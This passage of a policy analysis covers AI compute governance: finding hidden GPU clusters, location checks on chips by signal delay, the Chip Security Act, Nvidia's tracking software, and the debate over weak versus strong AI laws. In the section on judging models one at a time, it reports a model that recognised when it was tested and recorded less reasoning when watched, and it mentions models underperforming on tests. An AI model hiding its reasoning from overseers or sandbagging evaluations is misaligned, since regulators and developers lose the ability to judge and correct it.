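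Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could trace much of the remainder, which would leave around a million chips unaccounted for. That number is a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster, but it is not evidence that one exists, because the chips may be scattered among thousands of ordinary businesses.

The location of chips may be unknown even when their owner is known. Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres accounts for only about 15% of the chips, or roughly 3 million, but Epoch AI was looking for large sites it could confirm from public sources. A government with access to sales records, building permits and informants should be able to locate considerably more.

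Officials can also look for the buildings. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents continuously uses about 10 megawatts and must remove the same amount of heat. It typically needs an array of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, although the computers may occupy only 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, but only 3% of smaller ones do, so a small building with a row of towers stands out in satellite photographs.

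An operator with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same kind of air-cooled equipment as a hospital or supermarket. A site with 100 fits into a 12-metre shipping container with ordinary air conditioning. Smaller sites were also harder for Joshua Clymer's data centre classifier to detect. It found every site in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that level.

Four missed sites are a small sample, and Koopmanschap and Barten say that their figure of 10,000 rests on this one analysis. The analysis shows that detection works at that size, but it doesn't rule out detecting smaller sites. Intelligence agencies may already be able to find much smaller ones.

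Electricity records are of limited help in tracking GPUs. A utility can easily see a steady load of 10 megawatts, but the same pattern could come from a factory, a university campus or one of the 137 cryptocurrency mines that the US government has identified. Inspectors could plausibly check the world's estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts one by one, but there are 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Utilities also have to cooperate, and they may not if the government that regulates them is cheating.

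These estimates assume nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten think officials cannot rule out clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though the upper end would be difficult to conceal. In those cases an employee's tip may be more useful than satellite images. Whistleblower protection, usually a demand of those who want narrower rules, would therefore also help to enforce a cap. In May 2026 the US Senate passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would pay informants 10% to 30% of the fines from export violations they report, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*.

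### Detection compared with the proposed caps

Whether a floor of 10,000 H100-equivalents is low enough depends on the cap. The table shows how long a single site would need to reach each total at 50% utilisation.

| H100-equivalents | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 230 days | 6 years | 63 years | 630 years |
| 1,000 | 23 days | 230 days | 6 years | 63 years |
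| 10,000 | 2.3 days | 23 days | 230 days | 6 years |
| 100,000 | 6 hours | 2.3 days | 23 days | 230 days |

A cap of 10^27 FLOP is fairly safe from small hidden sites, since even a cluster just large enough to be detected would need six years to exceed it. A cap of 10^25 FLOP is much less safe, since 1,000 chips in an unremarkable building could exceed it in under eight months. At 10^24 FLOP, the cap in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, 100 chips are enough.

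Satellites help less as the cap gets lower, so enforcement depends more on having already tracked the chips. The institute's treaty relies on this tracking, with monitoring that starts at 16 H100s, about 1/600 the size of the smallest cluster satellites can detect. Satellites would be more useful for enforcing *A Narrow Path*, because a site that broke its speed limit would usually be large enough to see.

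A cap that falls as training methods improve will eventually be too low for physical detection to work. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, finds that spreading training over many small sites weakens regimes that register only large clusters, and recommends wider registration.

### Locating a chip by signal delay

The leading method of location verification measures how long a signal takes to travel to a chip and back:

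1. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a message.
2. The chip replies with a cryptographic proof of its identity, which modern GPUs can already produce.
3. The server measures the time between sending the message and receiving the reply.
4. Since no signal travels faster than light, that time sets a maximum distance.

Light covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a signal takes 1 millisecond to reach the chip and return, the chip can be no more than 150 kilometres away. The real distance is shorter, because signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of that speed and the chip takes time to respond.

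The method works because an owner can delay a reply but not speed it up. If a company claims that its chips are in Kuala Lumpur and a landmark server there gets a reply in 3 milliseconds, the chips must be within 450 kilometres of the server. A reply from Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometres away, would take at least about 17 milliseconds. A slow reply proves much less, since the chip may have moved or the network may just be congested.

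Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling* (2025) cites Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, who expects the method to show which country a chip is in but not much more. That is enough for export control. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* describes GPS as more precise but easier to fake, and estimates that a software-only version of the method would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

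Researchers have demonstrated the method on H100s. However, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that location technologies can be brittle and that nobody has tested them at scale. A demonstration on chips whose owner cooperates does not show how well the method would work against smugglers who have had a year to study it. Senator Tom Cotton, the Arkansas Republican who sponsors the main Senate bill on the subject, concedes in a letter from his office that "no tool is foolproof".

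The simplest way to defeat the check is to keep the chip off the internet. The server then gets no reply, and officials learn only that a chip is missing. This is still useful to an agency with few inspectors. Reuters quotes a supporter who says the check separates chips that smugglers very probably have not taken from chips that deserve an investigation.

Some legitimate data centres also keep their chips offline for security, and these need a different check. Auditors can visit and count the chips. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, an engineer describes another idea, in which neighbouring systems regularly confirm that they are still together, so a smuggler would have to move all of them at once. This reveals less to outsiders because it does not give the site's location.

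### Licences on the chip and inspectors on site

A chip's location does not show what it is computing, so several proposals would build the rules into the chip. With offline licensing, the chip's own low-level software would stop it from working unless it held a valid licence from a regulator. The owner could load the licence without connecting the chip to the internet. A regulator who suspected a forbidden run could refuse the next licence, and a stolen chip would stop working when its licence expired.

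Al Ramiah and colleagues propose offline licensing together with hardware limits on total computation, restrictions on which chips can work together, and locks on where a finished model can run. They acknowledge that some of these mechanisms, particularly those that require hardware changes, are not ready to use. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), which grew out of an August 2024 workshop of engineers and policy researchers, describes the attacks each mechanism might face and the research it still needs. Such mechanisms face much harder attacks than ordinary software does, because the owner has physical access to the chip and may have the resources of a state.

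Inspection is less elegant but more mature. Koopmanschap and Barten describe how it could work in monitored facilities like those in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's treaty. Tamper-proof cameras would watch the chips, and instruments outside the chips would measure their power use and network traffic. Inspectors could also rerun part of a declared job to see whether the results matched. This approach does not need perfect chips, because inspectors who still had doubts could cut the power to the whole building.

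Inspection requires owners and their governments to let inspectors in. Most of the more refined technical methods are meant to make inspection more acceptable by letting permitted work continue and checking it without exposing companies' secrets. Koopmanschap and Barten find that existing proposals include more measures for chips already under control than for acquiring or finding the others. That emphasis is understandable because monitored chips are easier to deal with, but progress on them does not help find unknown sites.

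### The Chip Security Act

The measure closest to becoming law is the Chip Security Act, which Cotton and a bipartisan group in the House introduced in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025). That month, federal prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to smuggle AI chips worth billions of dollars to China, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

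Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, offered a later version in June 2026 in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*. The Commerce Department would have 210 days to report on the available methods, 270 days to propose rules and a year to issue final ones. After that, anyone who exported an advanced AI chip would have to use a "chip security mechanism" that could show whether the chip had gone somewhere forbidden. The department could choose from four kinds:

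- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site
- periodic statements from a US company, or another body the department trusts, that it still controls all the chips
- location checks by signal delay
- any other method that gives the department enough confidence

The department could set different requirements for different regions and buyers. It would be allowed, but not required, to keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user. It could waive any requirement that unduly burdened American competitiveness, if the department met certain other conditions.

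The act's exclusions matter more to safety advocates. The act would not direct the department to require a kill switch, a location check that needs new hardware, or a mechanism on any chip inside the United States. It would also exclude chips not meant for data centres.

In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Laiba Rehman (2026), a safety campaigner with no legal training, finds two faults in an earlier version of the bill that remain in Huizenga's text. Rehman argues that "periodic" audits need not be surprise audits, so a dishonest operator could return missing chips or remove illegal ones before the auditors arrived. Nuclear inspectors avoid this by arriving at short notice. Rehman also objects to the deadlines. The original bill allowed 180 days for the basic mechanisms, half what later versions allow, and stronger ones might take about four years. If the bill passed this month,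 exporters might not have to comply until December 2027.

A year seems reasonable for a new rule. Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, an IAPS guide for policymakers, selects mechanisms that governments could put in place in about that time. The bill doesn't prevent the department from acting sooner, and Rehman wants supporters to press the department to do so.

The bill's sponsors want to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for half a century. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last of the negotiators approved adding it and two other chip bills on 3 December 2026, and that the text had changed little. Congress had not yet voted on the final package. Earlier that day, in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation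 to rein in chip sales* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI put the chance that at least a couple of the chip measures would pass at up to 65%, and the agreement probably raises that chance.

The two companion bills restrict sales rather than track them. The AI Overwatch Act would stop Nvidia from selling chips as powerful as its Blackwell generation to China for at least 18 months and give Congress more say over exports. The Match Act would press allies to limit sales of chipmaking machines, such as ASML's. The Match Act also matters for a future cap, because if China later built its own supply chain, inspectors could no longer track world production through today's few firms.

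### Nvidia's change of position

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was no evidence that any AI chips had been diverted. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the Chip Security Act and called its requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsors the bill, has since said that Nvidia's representatives told him in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this." They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed his account.

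An Nvidia product supports Foster's view. In December 2025, Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence, software that customers install to monitor their GPUs. It estimates the GPUs' locations from the data they report and from network delays, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. Its use was largely voluntary for most of 2026.

That changed after Huang resigned on 12 November 2026, following reports about his relationship with an executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that buys Nvidia chips. The US is investigating Megaspeed for suspected smuggling, and the company denies wrongdoing. Nvidia reinstated Huang eleven days after he resigned. On 30 November, it announced that specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to use Fleet Intelligence, and that it would continue to inspect customers' sites.

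The software now covers more than 100,000 GPUs, about 0.5% of the chips in Epoch AI's count. Korea JoongAng Daily notes that it does not send data directly to Nvidia and cannot identify smuggled chips by itself. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* adds that Nvidia has not disclosed any penalty for customers who refuse. Nvidia's rule shows that large-scale tracking is practical, but these gaps mean it is not a substitute for a law. Nvidia also earns money from each sale, so it has little reason to look hard for the customers it would lose.

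### Security, privacy, cost and sovereignty

Critics object on security grounds that attackers could also use any hidden control in a chip. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law compares the bill to the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US government promoted in the 1990s and that let officials read the messages. Only one commercial phone used it. Nvidia makes a similar argument with its slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware."

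The objection is much stronger against on-chip licensing than against location checks. Attackers who gained control of a licensing system could shut down data centres across a continent, while control of a landmark server would mostly reveal where chips are. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies in *The Chip Security Act* that the act "explicitly forbids" kill switches. That overstates Huizenga's version, which provides only that nothing in it directs the department to require them.

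Location checks reveal nothing about a customer's model or data. The optional record is more sensitive because it would show who owns chips, how many they own and where they are. Anyone who stole it could locate the world's AI data centres outside the United States. Verifying workloads would intrude further, and Congress has moved away from that idea. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) still mentions workload verification as something to study, but Huizenga's later version does not.

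The direct cost seems small. In *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office estimates that the Commerce Department would need ten more staff, at a cost of $12 million by 2031. It also expects new legal duties to cost companies less than $214 million a year. That figure excludes the tracking itself, because exporters of these chips already need a licence and budget rules do not count extra conditions on a licence as a new duty. The cost of tracking to industry will depend on which mechanisms the department chooses. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology concluded in September 2026 that signal checks were the cheapest, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus chips* (2026).

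Ten is also very few people for this work. Tracking even a million exported chips would make each person responsible for 100,000. Software can sort the chips into groups, but someone would still have to travel to investigate if, for example, 5,000 chips in Malaysia stopped responding.

The sovereignty objection is the hardest to answer. A US agency could keep a list of equipment inside other countries while exempting every chip at home. CGTN (2025), a Chinese state broadcaster, asks whether such rules are legitimate security policy or state overreach. China has an obvious interest in that argument, but a friendly government might also dislike the arrangement. Huizenga's text partly accommodates other countries by requiring the department to explain how its rules work where data laws are strict, and by letting it recommend easier export terms for chips that carry a mechanism. Buyers who accepted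 tracking might then receive more chips, which would please Nvidia but add to the world's stock of compute.

### A measure that two camps want

People who disagree about much else in AI policy support tracking chips. Dorsey (2026), writing for the conservative Heritage Foundation in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, supports it as a way to keep American chips from China. The House committee's chairman, Brian Mast, described the bill as a way of "winning the AI Arms Race". The Center for AI Safety Action Fund also bases its public case on export control. Rehman, who wants an international pause, argues that chip records should be compulsory because they would help to verify a later treaty.

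By campaigning for a tracking law, an advocacy group can avoid part of the choice between large and small demands. Like the narrower measures, such a law can pass soon, and it would put in place some of the equipment needed for a cap on large training runs. For example, the landmark servers used to detect smuggled chips could later help confirm that a treaty partner's chips are where it declared them.

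However, the two purposes partly conflict. Export control uses tracking to deny chips to China, whereas an international cap would need China to agree to have its own chips tracked. After years of treating American location software as a weapon, the Chinese government may be slow to accept it from an inspector. Koopmanschap and Barten do not examine how each side would check the other's domestic enforcement. A treaty might need landmark servers under joint control, or inspectors from neutral countries, so that neither side had to trust the other's equipment.

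### Uses that tracking does not control

Checking a chip's location does not show whether it is being used to train a forbidden model. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* explains that some Chinese companies already avoid export controls by renting Nvidia chips in foreign data centres, where the chips would pass a location check.

Governments have started to regulate this kind of use separately. Since 19 November 2026, a Commerce Department rule has required licences for certain shipments to overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to companies based in China. An operator may also need a licence to start using chips it already has to supply such a company, according to *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* by Kasanmascheff. The House has passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let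 the department require licences for remote access itself. These rules are closer to what a cap would require because they depend on who is using the chips and how much compute they get.

The Chip Security Act also doesn't give anyone the power to switch off a missing chip. Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require advanced processors to have a licence to operate and to verify it before connecting. Reuters reported in 2025 that verifying licences would be more technically complex than checking location.

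The act's largest gap as a way to enforce a national cap is its exemption for chips in the United States. A company that trained a model of 10^28 FLOP in Texas would break any of the proposed caps, but its chips would never have to respond to a landmark server. The act would also miss chips made in China and those already abroad, unless their owners transferred them after the rules took effect. Congress could extend the registry to domestic data centres with existing technology, but it would then be regulating American AI companies as well as foreign buyers, and the coalition that supports tracking might break up as a result.

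## Arguments and models on asking for much or little

A law that tracks chips could later help enforce a cap on training runs. In June 2026, Dickens asked whether weak AI rules in general prepare the way for strong ones. His main concern is human extinction, and he expects weak rules to do little directly to prevent it. Mandatory safety tests, for example, have only a small chance of catching a fatal problem, because an AI system capable of killing everyone could probably fool its testers. Forcing companies to shut down any model that looked too dangerous would do more, but would require a strong law.

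Dickens sees more value in what weak rules make possible later. A government can't enforce a ban unless it knows who can build advanced AI, so it first needs a way to monitor developers or hardware. Published test results and whistleblowers could reveal frightening behaviour early enough for governments to react. Politicians who have voted for one AI law might find the next one easier to accept. He thinks the public already supports strong rules, so this last point concerns only politicians.

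Weak rules could also make stronger ones harder to pass. Campaigners might spend time on them that they need for the stronger ones, and legislators might decide that they have already dealt with AI. Dickens looked for evidence on whether small changes in the law lead to large ones, and found examples in both directions. Even where a strong law followed a weak one, a change in public attitudes might have caused both. The best study he found, a 1983 review of experiments on small requests, had mixed results.

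How much a later strong law would benefit also depends on the measure. The table gives Dickens's view of seven measures, and what an agency that enforced licences or a cap could get from each.

| Measure | Dickens's view | Use to a later licensing agency |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls on chips | Nearly a free win, but no help with competition between American companies | Records of who buys chips |
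| Government standards body | Useful, partly because it settles who would oversee companies | Trained staff |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | Overrated, but among the better weak rules | Evidence for refusing a licence |
| Published safety frameworks | A minor gain, and companies may write empty ones | Very little |
| Advance notice of large training runs | Harmless, but with no clear effect alone | A list of runs to check |
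| Whistleblower protection | A free win with a small effect | Tips about hidden runs |
| Incident reports | Less promising than tests, because they depend on luck | Evidence of what goes wrong |

Advance notice of training runs does almost nothing by itself, but Dickens accepts that a government would need it before restricting training. The published frameworks that the state laws centre on would be of very little use to a licensing agency. A group that hopes to build towards a strong law should therefore check which duties a weak bill contains.

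Dickens concludes that weak rules are good and strong rules are much better, and he would put extra effort into strong ones. He calls his own arguments "far from definitive" and has some sympathy for people who think weak rules matter more now. He thinks the choice for someone who works in policy probably depends more on their situation than on which kind of rule is better in the abstract.

### Supporting a bill and working for it

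Legislators rarely offer advocates an ideal bill. Salib (2025), in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many*, argues that people who fear AI disasters should accept a reasonable bill when one comes. He was answering commentators such as Dean Ball, Kevin Frazier and Alan Rozenshtein, who agree that AI could cause catastrophes but opposed either California's SB 1047 or New York's RAISE Act. They objected to vague terms and doubted that state officials had the resources to enforce such technical laws.

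Salib, who is sceptical of most AI regulation, replies that nearly every law has these faults. He thinks it makes sense to reject a bill in favour of federal action only if the critic can describe a better federal law and has reason to expect Congress to pass it. In June 2025 he saw no prospect of that under the Trump administration. He also thought four years was far too long to wait, because language models had taken about that long to go from curiosities to elite programmers.

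Events since then partly support him. He expected other states to copy a well-drafted law rather than write incompatible ones, and New York and Illinois did follow California's design closely. But the bill he defended became weaker before it took its final form. Its original penalties of $10 million to $30 million were ten times the maximum fines in the final law. An advocate who accepts a modest bill may end up with an even weaker law. The FRONTIER Act is also now before Congress, so a critic of state laws can at least point to a federal alternative.

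Salib argues against opposing a modest bill, which is different from arguing that a small group should spend its year working on one. Dickens largely agrees with him about endorsements. SB 53 and the RAISE Act were not competing with stronger bills, so publicly supporting them had almost no downside for groups, and many did so. The main downside Dickens sees is that a group that demands a worldwide halt may confuse a few people by also praising a transparency law.

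Drafting a bill and meeting legislators take much more work than issuing a statement, so the disagreement about weak and strong rules is mostly about how groups should use their staff and access to officials.

### Building capacity before restricting AI

Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock think modest measures are the right policy, not just the easiest to pass. In *Radical Optionality* (April 2026), they assume that AI as important as the industrial revolution may arrive within ten years, and that nobody knows what it will be able to do or how best to govern it. They also assume that governments will have to oversee it in some way because of its military uses, and that building institutions that can do this well takes years. They conclude that governments should hire experts, test models and collect information now, but delay restrictions until they know what they need to restrict.

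The plan is radical in how much it would spend. Winter and Bullock would accept almost any cost to taxpayers because they think even a 5% chance of improving such a large transition would be worth the money. But they expect the burden on companies to be small. For example, a reporting rule the Biden administration proposed would have required about five companies to email the Commerce Department every few months.

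They give two main reasons to delay restrictions. The first is that legislators are bad at predicting technology. In 1992, for instance, Congress passed a law on home audio taping that personal computers soon made mostly obsolete. The second is that regulations are hard to undo. But a weak law can be as hard to undo as a strong one. A duty to report leaves a government free to act later, but the same bill may contain exemptions or a preemption clause that rule out some of those actions.

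Winter and Bullock also argue that a treaty against frontier AI or a ban on building data centres has no realistic chance in the near future. They think such policies would be bad anyway, but say that people who want them should support capacity-building too. Their argument is a good reason for a group to add modest measures to its requests, but a weaker reason to stop campaigning for strong ones, and Winter and Bullock do not ask anyone to stop.

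A capacity-first plan depends on the government having enough time to act once it recognises a danger. Readers debated whether it would on the blog of the AI Futures Project, which, according to Axios' *First look* (2026), is a nonprofit that wants to delay superintelligence until 2040. One reader estimated that a new law on the pace of AI development would take four to six years to produce an enforceable rule. Another replied that Congress passed emergency bills within days after the September 2001 attacks and during the COVID-19 pandemic.

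Both could be right, because Congress can vote much faster than an agency can recruit engineers and write regulations. That supports building institutions early, as Winter and Bullock argue, and also drafting a strong bill before it has majority support. A third reader gave the example of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a US law on company accounts that passed about eight months after the energy company Enron collapsed.

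Some modest laws build much more capacity than others. SB 53 leaves enforcement to California's attorney general, whose office need not employ anyone who can test a model. The FRONTIER Act would create an under secretary with the power to write rules and license inspectors. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) go further in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, proposing a new expert agency for safety testing, competition and data protection. They worry about "regulatory debt", which builds up when a government keeps applying laws written for other purposes. The Commerce Department recently did this when it used export controls to suspend access to Anthropic's models. It lifted the restriction within weeks after informal negotiations, so the episode left no lasting rules or institution.

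### Judging one model at a time

Many of the rules under discussion require someone to decide whether a particular model is too dangerous. Responding to Amodei's outline on 30 November 2026, the day it was published, Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, argued that this approach is bound to fail. According to Common Dreams, a progressive news site, they argued that neither scientists nor regulators can reliably determine how dangerous a model might become. They warned that under Amodei's plan companies might "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval".

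Their criticism also applies to much stricter laws. The Center for AI Policy's licensing bill, like Amodei's plan, would make officials judge whether a model is safe to release. If nobody can tell, the bill would stop the developer, while Amodei's plan would let it go ahead. So if the danger really is impossible to measure, the bill becomes a ban and Amodei's plan approves almost everything.

A recent case gives Westover and Sheffield some support. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026), OpenAI's Astra model recognised about half the time that it was being tested. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when researchers told it someone was reading. The testers told OpenAI they could not determine whether the model was safe, but OpenAI still released it.

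But tests can still provide good grounds for blocking a model, even if they provide weaker grounds for declaring one safe. If a model breaks into a well-defended network during a test, officials know that it can do so. If it fails, it may lack the ability or may be performing below its best. A law that used tests only to block models would still catch some dangerous ones, without issuing approvals that could mislead people.

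Another approach is to write rules that do not depend on measuring danger. Readers of the AI Futures Project's blog describe a staged plan that begins with rules on how companies divide up their compute. Audits would follow, and rules based on risk would come only once institutions could apply them. One option in the plan would let AI systems help with AI research only if their training had ended at least nine months earlier, so an inspector would need to know when training ended instead of estimating how dangerous a system is.

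The nine-month rule would be stricter than the 60 to 90 days in Amodei's outline, which Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, considers too short. One reader objected that under the nine-month rule, more capable models would accumulate without real-world experience of how they behave. The reader also thought it would be hard to define when training ends. Developers often continue to train a model after releasing it, so a company might claim that it was only updating an old model.

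### A model in which weak rules backfire

The title of one formal study sounds like a warning against all modest laws. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, actually prove something narrower, about rules for companies that adapt someone else's AI model. Their model has a regulator, a developer that builds a general-purpose AI system, and a specialist that adapts the system for a particular use, such as medical screening. They act in this order:

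1. The regulator announces a minimum level of safety for the developer, the specialist or both.
2. The two companies agree how to share their revenue.
3. The developer builds the system to a certain level of safety, or drops out.
4. The specialist can raise the level further, or drop out.
5. The companies sell the product and divide the revenue.

In the simplest version, revenue is proportional to the safety of the final product. Each company's costs rise with the square of the safety it adds, so every further improvement costs more than the last. If *d* is the level the developer reaches, *s* is the final level and the companies split the revenue equally, their profits are:

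developer's profit = 0.5 × s − d²

specialist's profit = 0.5 × s − (s − d)²

Without regulation, the developer chooses a safety level of 0.25 and the specialist adds 0.25, so the final product's level is 0.50. Each company earns 0.1875.

If the regulator requires only the specialist to reach 0.49, the developer can stop spending on safety, because the specialist will have to make up the difference. The specialist then pays for all the safety work and stops at exactly 0.49, so the product is less safe than it would be without the rule. The developer's profit rises to 0.245, while the specialist's falls to about 0.005.

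With these numbers, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 makes the product less safe. A minimum just above 0.375 reduces safety the most, by almost a quarter. A minimum below 0.375 changes nothing, because the developer earns more by continuing to invest. A minimum above 0.50 makes the product safer, but above 2 the companies can't make a profit and there is no product.

Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak minimum for the specialist backfires under any fixed revenue split that gives both companies a share, not just an equal one. A minimum at or above the unregulated level never backfires. They also work through a case where the companies bargain over the split after the regulator announces a minimum of 0.49. The developer gets about 88% of the revenue, and the product again reaches only 0.49.

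This result doesn't apply to SB 53, the RAISE Act or the FRONTIER Act, which put duties on general-purpose developers. In another example, with one developer and three specialists, a minimum for the developer alone slightly raised safety in all three uses, while a minimum for the specialists alone lowered it in two. Rules for both can even help the companies, because each can rely on the other to do its part. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the specialist 1, safety doubles and each company earns 0.25.

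The model is therefore most relevant to rules on how AI is used, such as the Texas bill on automated decisions. If advocates accept a law that regulates hospitals and employers but exempts the developers that supply their AI, those developers may respond by doing less to make it safe.

The model also assumes that customers pay more for a safer product. That is plausible for a medical tool that makes fewer mistakes, but much less so for protection against a biological attack on strangers. If customers paid a tenth as much for safety, the safety level without regulation would be only 0.05, so a weak rule could reduce it very little, and only minimums between 0.0375 and 0.05 would backfire. The model also leaves out legislatures and voters, so it cannot show whether a weak law makes a strong one more or less likely.

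### An example with invented numbers

A simple calculation shows how much the effect on later laws could matter. All the numbers are invented. Suppose a group can spend the next two years campaigning for either of two laws:

- **A strong law**, such as a training cap, has a 3% chance of passing and would remove 40% of the risk from AI. The campaign is worth 0.03 × 40 = 1.2 percentage points of risk.
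- **A modest law**, such as a disclosure law, has a 50% chance of passing and would remove 2% of the risk. The campaign is worth 0.5 × 2 = 1.0 point.

The two campaigns are almost equally valuable. But the modest campaign might also change the chance that a strong law passes later. If it raises that chance by two percentage points, because officials gain experience and useful information, it adds 0.02 × 40 = 0.8 points, for a total value of 1.8. If it lowers the chance by the same amount, because legislators lose interest, its total value is 0.2.

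Which campaign is better therefore depends on how they affect the chance of a later strong law. With these numbers, the modest campaign is better if it raises that chance by more than half a percentage point. No experiment or historical comparison could reliably detect a difference that small.

The answer also depends on the chance that the strong law passes now.

| Chance of the strong law now | Value of the strong campaign | Change in the chance of a later strong law at which the campaigns are equal |
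|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.4 points | −1.5 percentage points |
| 3% | 1.2 points | +0.5 percentage points |
| 6% | 2.4 points | +3.5 percentage points |

People who agree completely about the dangers of AI can therefore recommend different campaigns because they disagree about Congress. At 1%, the modest campaign is better even if it somewhat reduces the chance of a strong law later, but at 6% it is better only if it raises that chance considerably.

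The calculation counts the whole chance that a law passes as the group's contribution, which usually overstates it. If the modest law had a 45% chance without the group's help, the group would add only five percentage points, lowering risk by 0.1 points. If the strong law had a 2% chance without help, the group would add one percentage point, lowering risk by 0.4 points. A bill that is likely to pass may thus be a poor use of a group's time, especially if it already has powerful supporters.

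The timing of the later law also matters. A strong law does no good if it passes after someone has built an uncontrollable system, so anyone who expects such a system within a few years should give less weight to long-term benefits. That is partly why Dickens prefers to work on strong rules now. But having only a few years also makes a campaign for strong rules less likely to succeed in time.

### Preemption as the price of a federal law

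Companies would generally rather follow one federal law than several different state laws, so advocates can offer preemption in exchange for federal duties. Deciding how much to ask for in return is difficult.

Salib objects to preempting state laws before a federal law exists to replace them, because Congress can still override bad state laws later if they multiply. Winter and Bullock also want to wait, although they think federal regulation is better in principle. They want Congress to decide on a federal rule first and then override only the state laws on the same subject. They say Congress has always followed this order with emerging technologies.

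The original version of a June 2025 proposal would have barred states from enforcing AI laws for ten years without putting any federal rules in their place. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposal from a budget bill. Winter and Bullock point out that only 27 bills became law in 2023, so Congress would probably not have corrected a mistake quickly.

By this test, the FRONTIER Act is a much better bargain, because it would replace most of the state duties it overrides with stricter federal ones. However, its preemption is permanent. If auditors missed a serious danger in 2028, California could not tighten its own audit rules in response, and advocates would have to persuade Congress again.

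There are good reasons to give something up for a federal law. Winter and Bullock note that states generally lack the capacity to securely handle detailed, sensitive reports about AI models. A federal agency could receive such reports and combine them with secret intelligence. A single set of rules also saves companies work that doesn't improve safety.

But preemption can make a modest law less valuable than it looks. In the invented example, suppose the federal law removes 2% of the risk but replaces state laws that already remove 1%. The net gain is then 1%, and the campaign is worth 0.5 points instead of 1.0. If preemption also reduces the chance of a later strong law by two percentage points, the campaign's value falls to −0.3 points, which is worse than not campaigning.

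Advocates also lose some of their bargaining power if they accept permanent preemption, because companies that already have a single national standard have less reason to accept a strong law. If preemption expired after a few years, the companies would return to Congress to seek a renewal. A federal minimum that lets states do more would avoid the problem, but it would give companies much less of what they want.

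Amodei says he wants a federal law that would leave "states largely free to adopt stronger protections". Bullock, who also works for the policy institute LawAI, doubts that Anthropic will act on this. In Common Dreams, he points out that the only federal bill the company has promoted was its October draft, which would have preempted some state laws. Advocates should therefore judge a company's position by the text it supports in Congress, particularly when its essays and its lobbying conflict.

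### Laws that tighten automatically

A law can be weak when it passes and become stronger later without another vote. Winter and Bullock recommend doing this with if-then rules, which take effect only when a specified event occurs. For example, a law might require only reports at first, then ban further training once a model can copy itself to other computers without help.

This makes agreement easier because people disagree about the risk. A legislator who considers self-copying AI science fiction gives up little by voting for the rule, while one who expects it next year gets a strong law. The group also avoids starting a new campaign during an emergency.

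Amodei's plan would block models above certain levels of capability, but the measures of capability are still in development. In Business Standard's *Cyber experts question Anthropic CEO Amodei's proposals for AI regulation*, Pankit Desai, who runs a cybersecurity company, argues that the rule cannot be enforced until those measures exist. A trigger based on tests also has the weakness that Astra exposed, since a model that recognises a test may perform below its real ability.

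A trigger based on a fixed number is easier to check but soon goes out of date. SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Winter and Bullock note that within months the Chinese company DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the base model of its advanced R1 system. They would let an agency update such definitions, with oversight from elected officials. But an agency that can tighten a definition can usually loosen it too, so advocates may want the law to limit how far the agency can change it.

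Some triggers for stricter rules need less judgement, such as the theft of a leading model's weights or an AI agent breaking into another company's systems. But the rules would then arrive only after something had gone wrong. A calendar date would require no judgement and would not depend on an incident happening first. Congress could pass a disclosure law now and provide that licensing starts in 2029 unless it votes otherwise.

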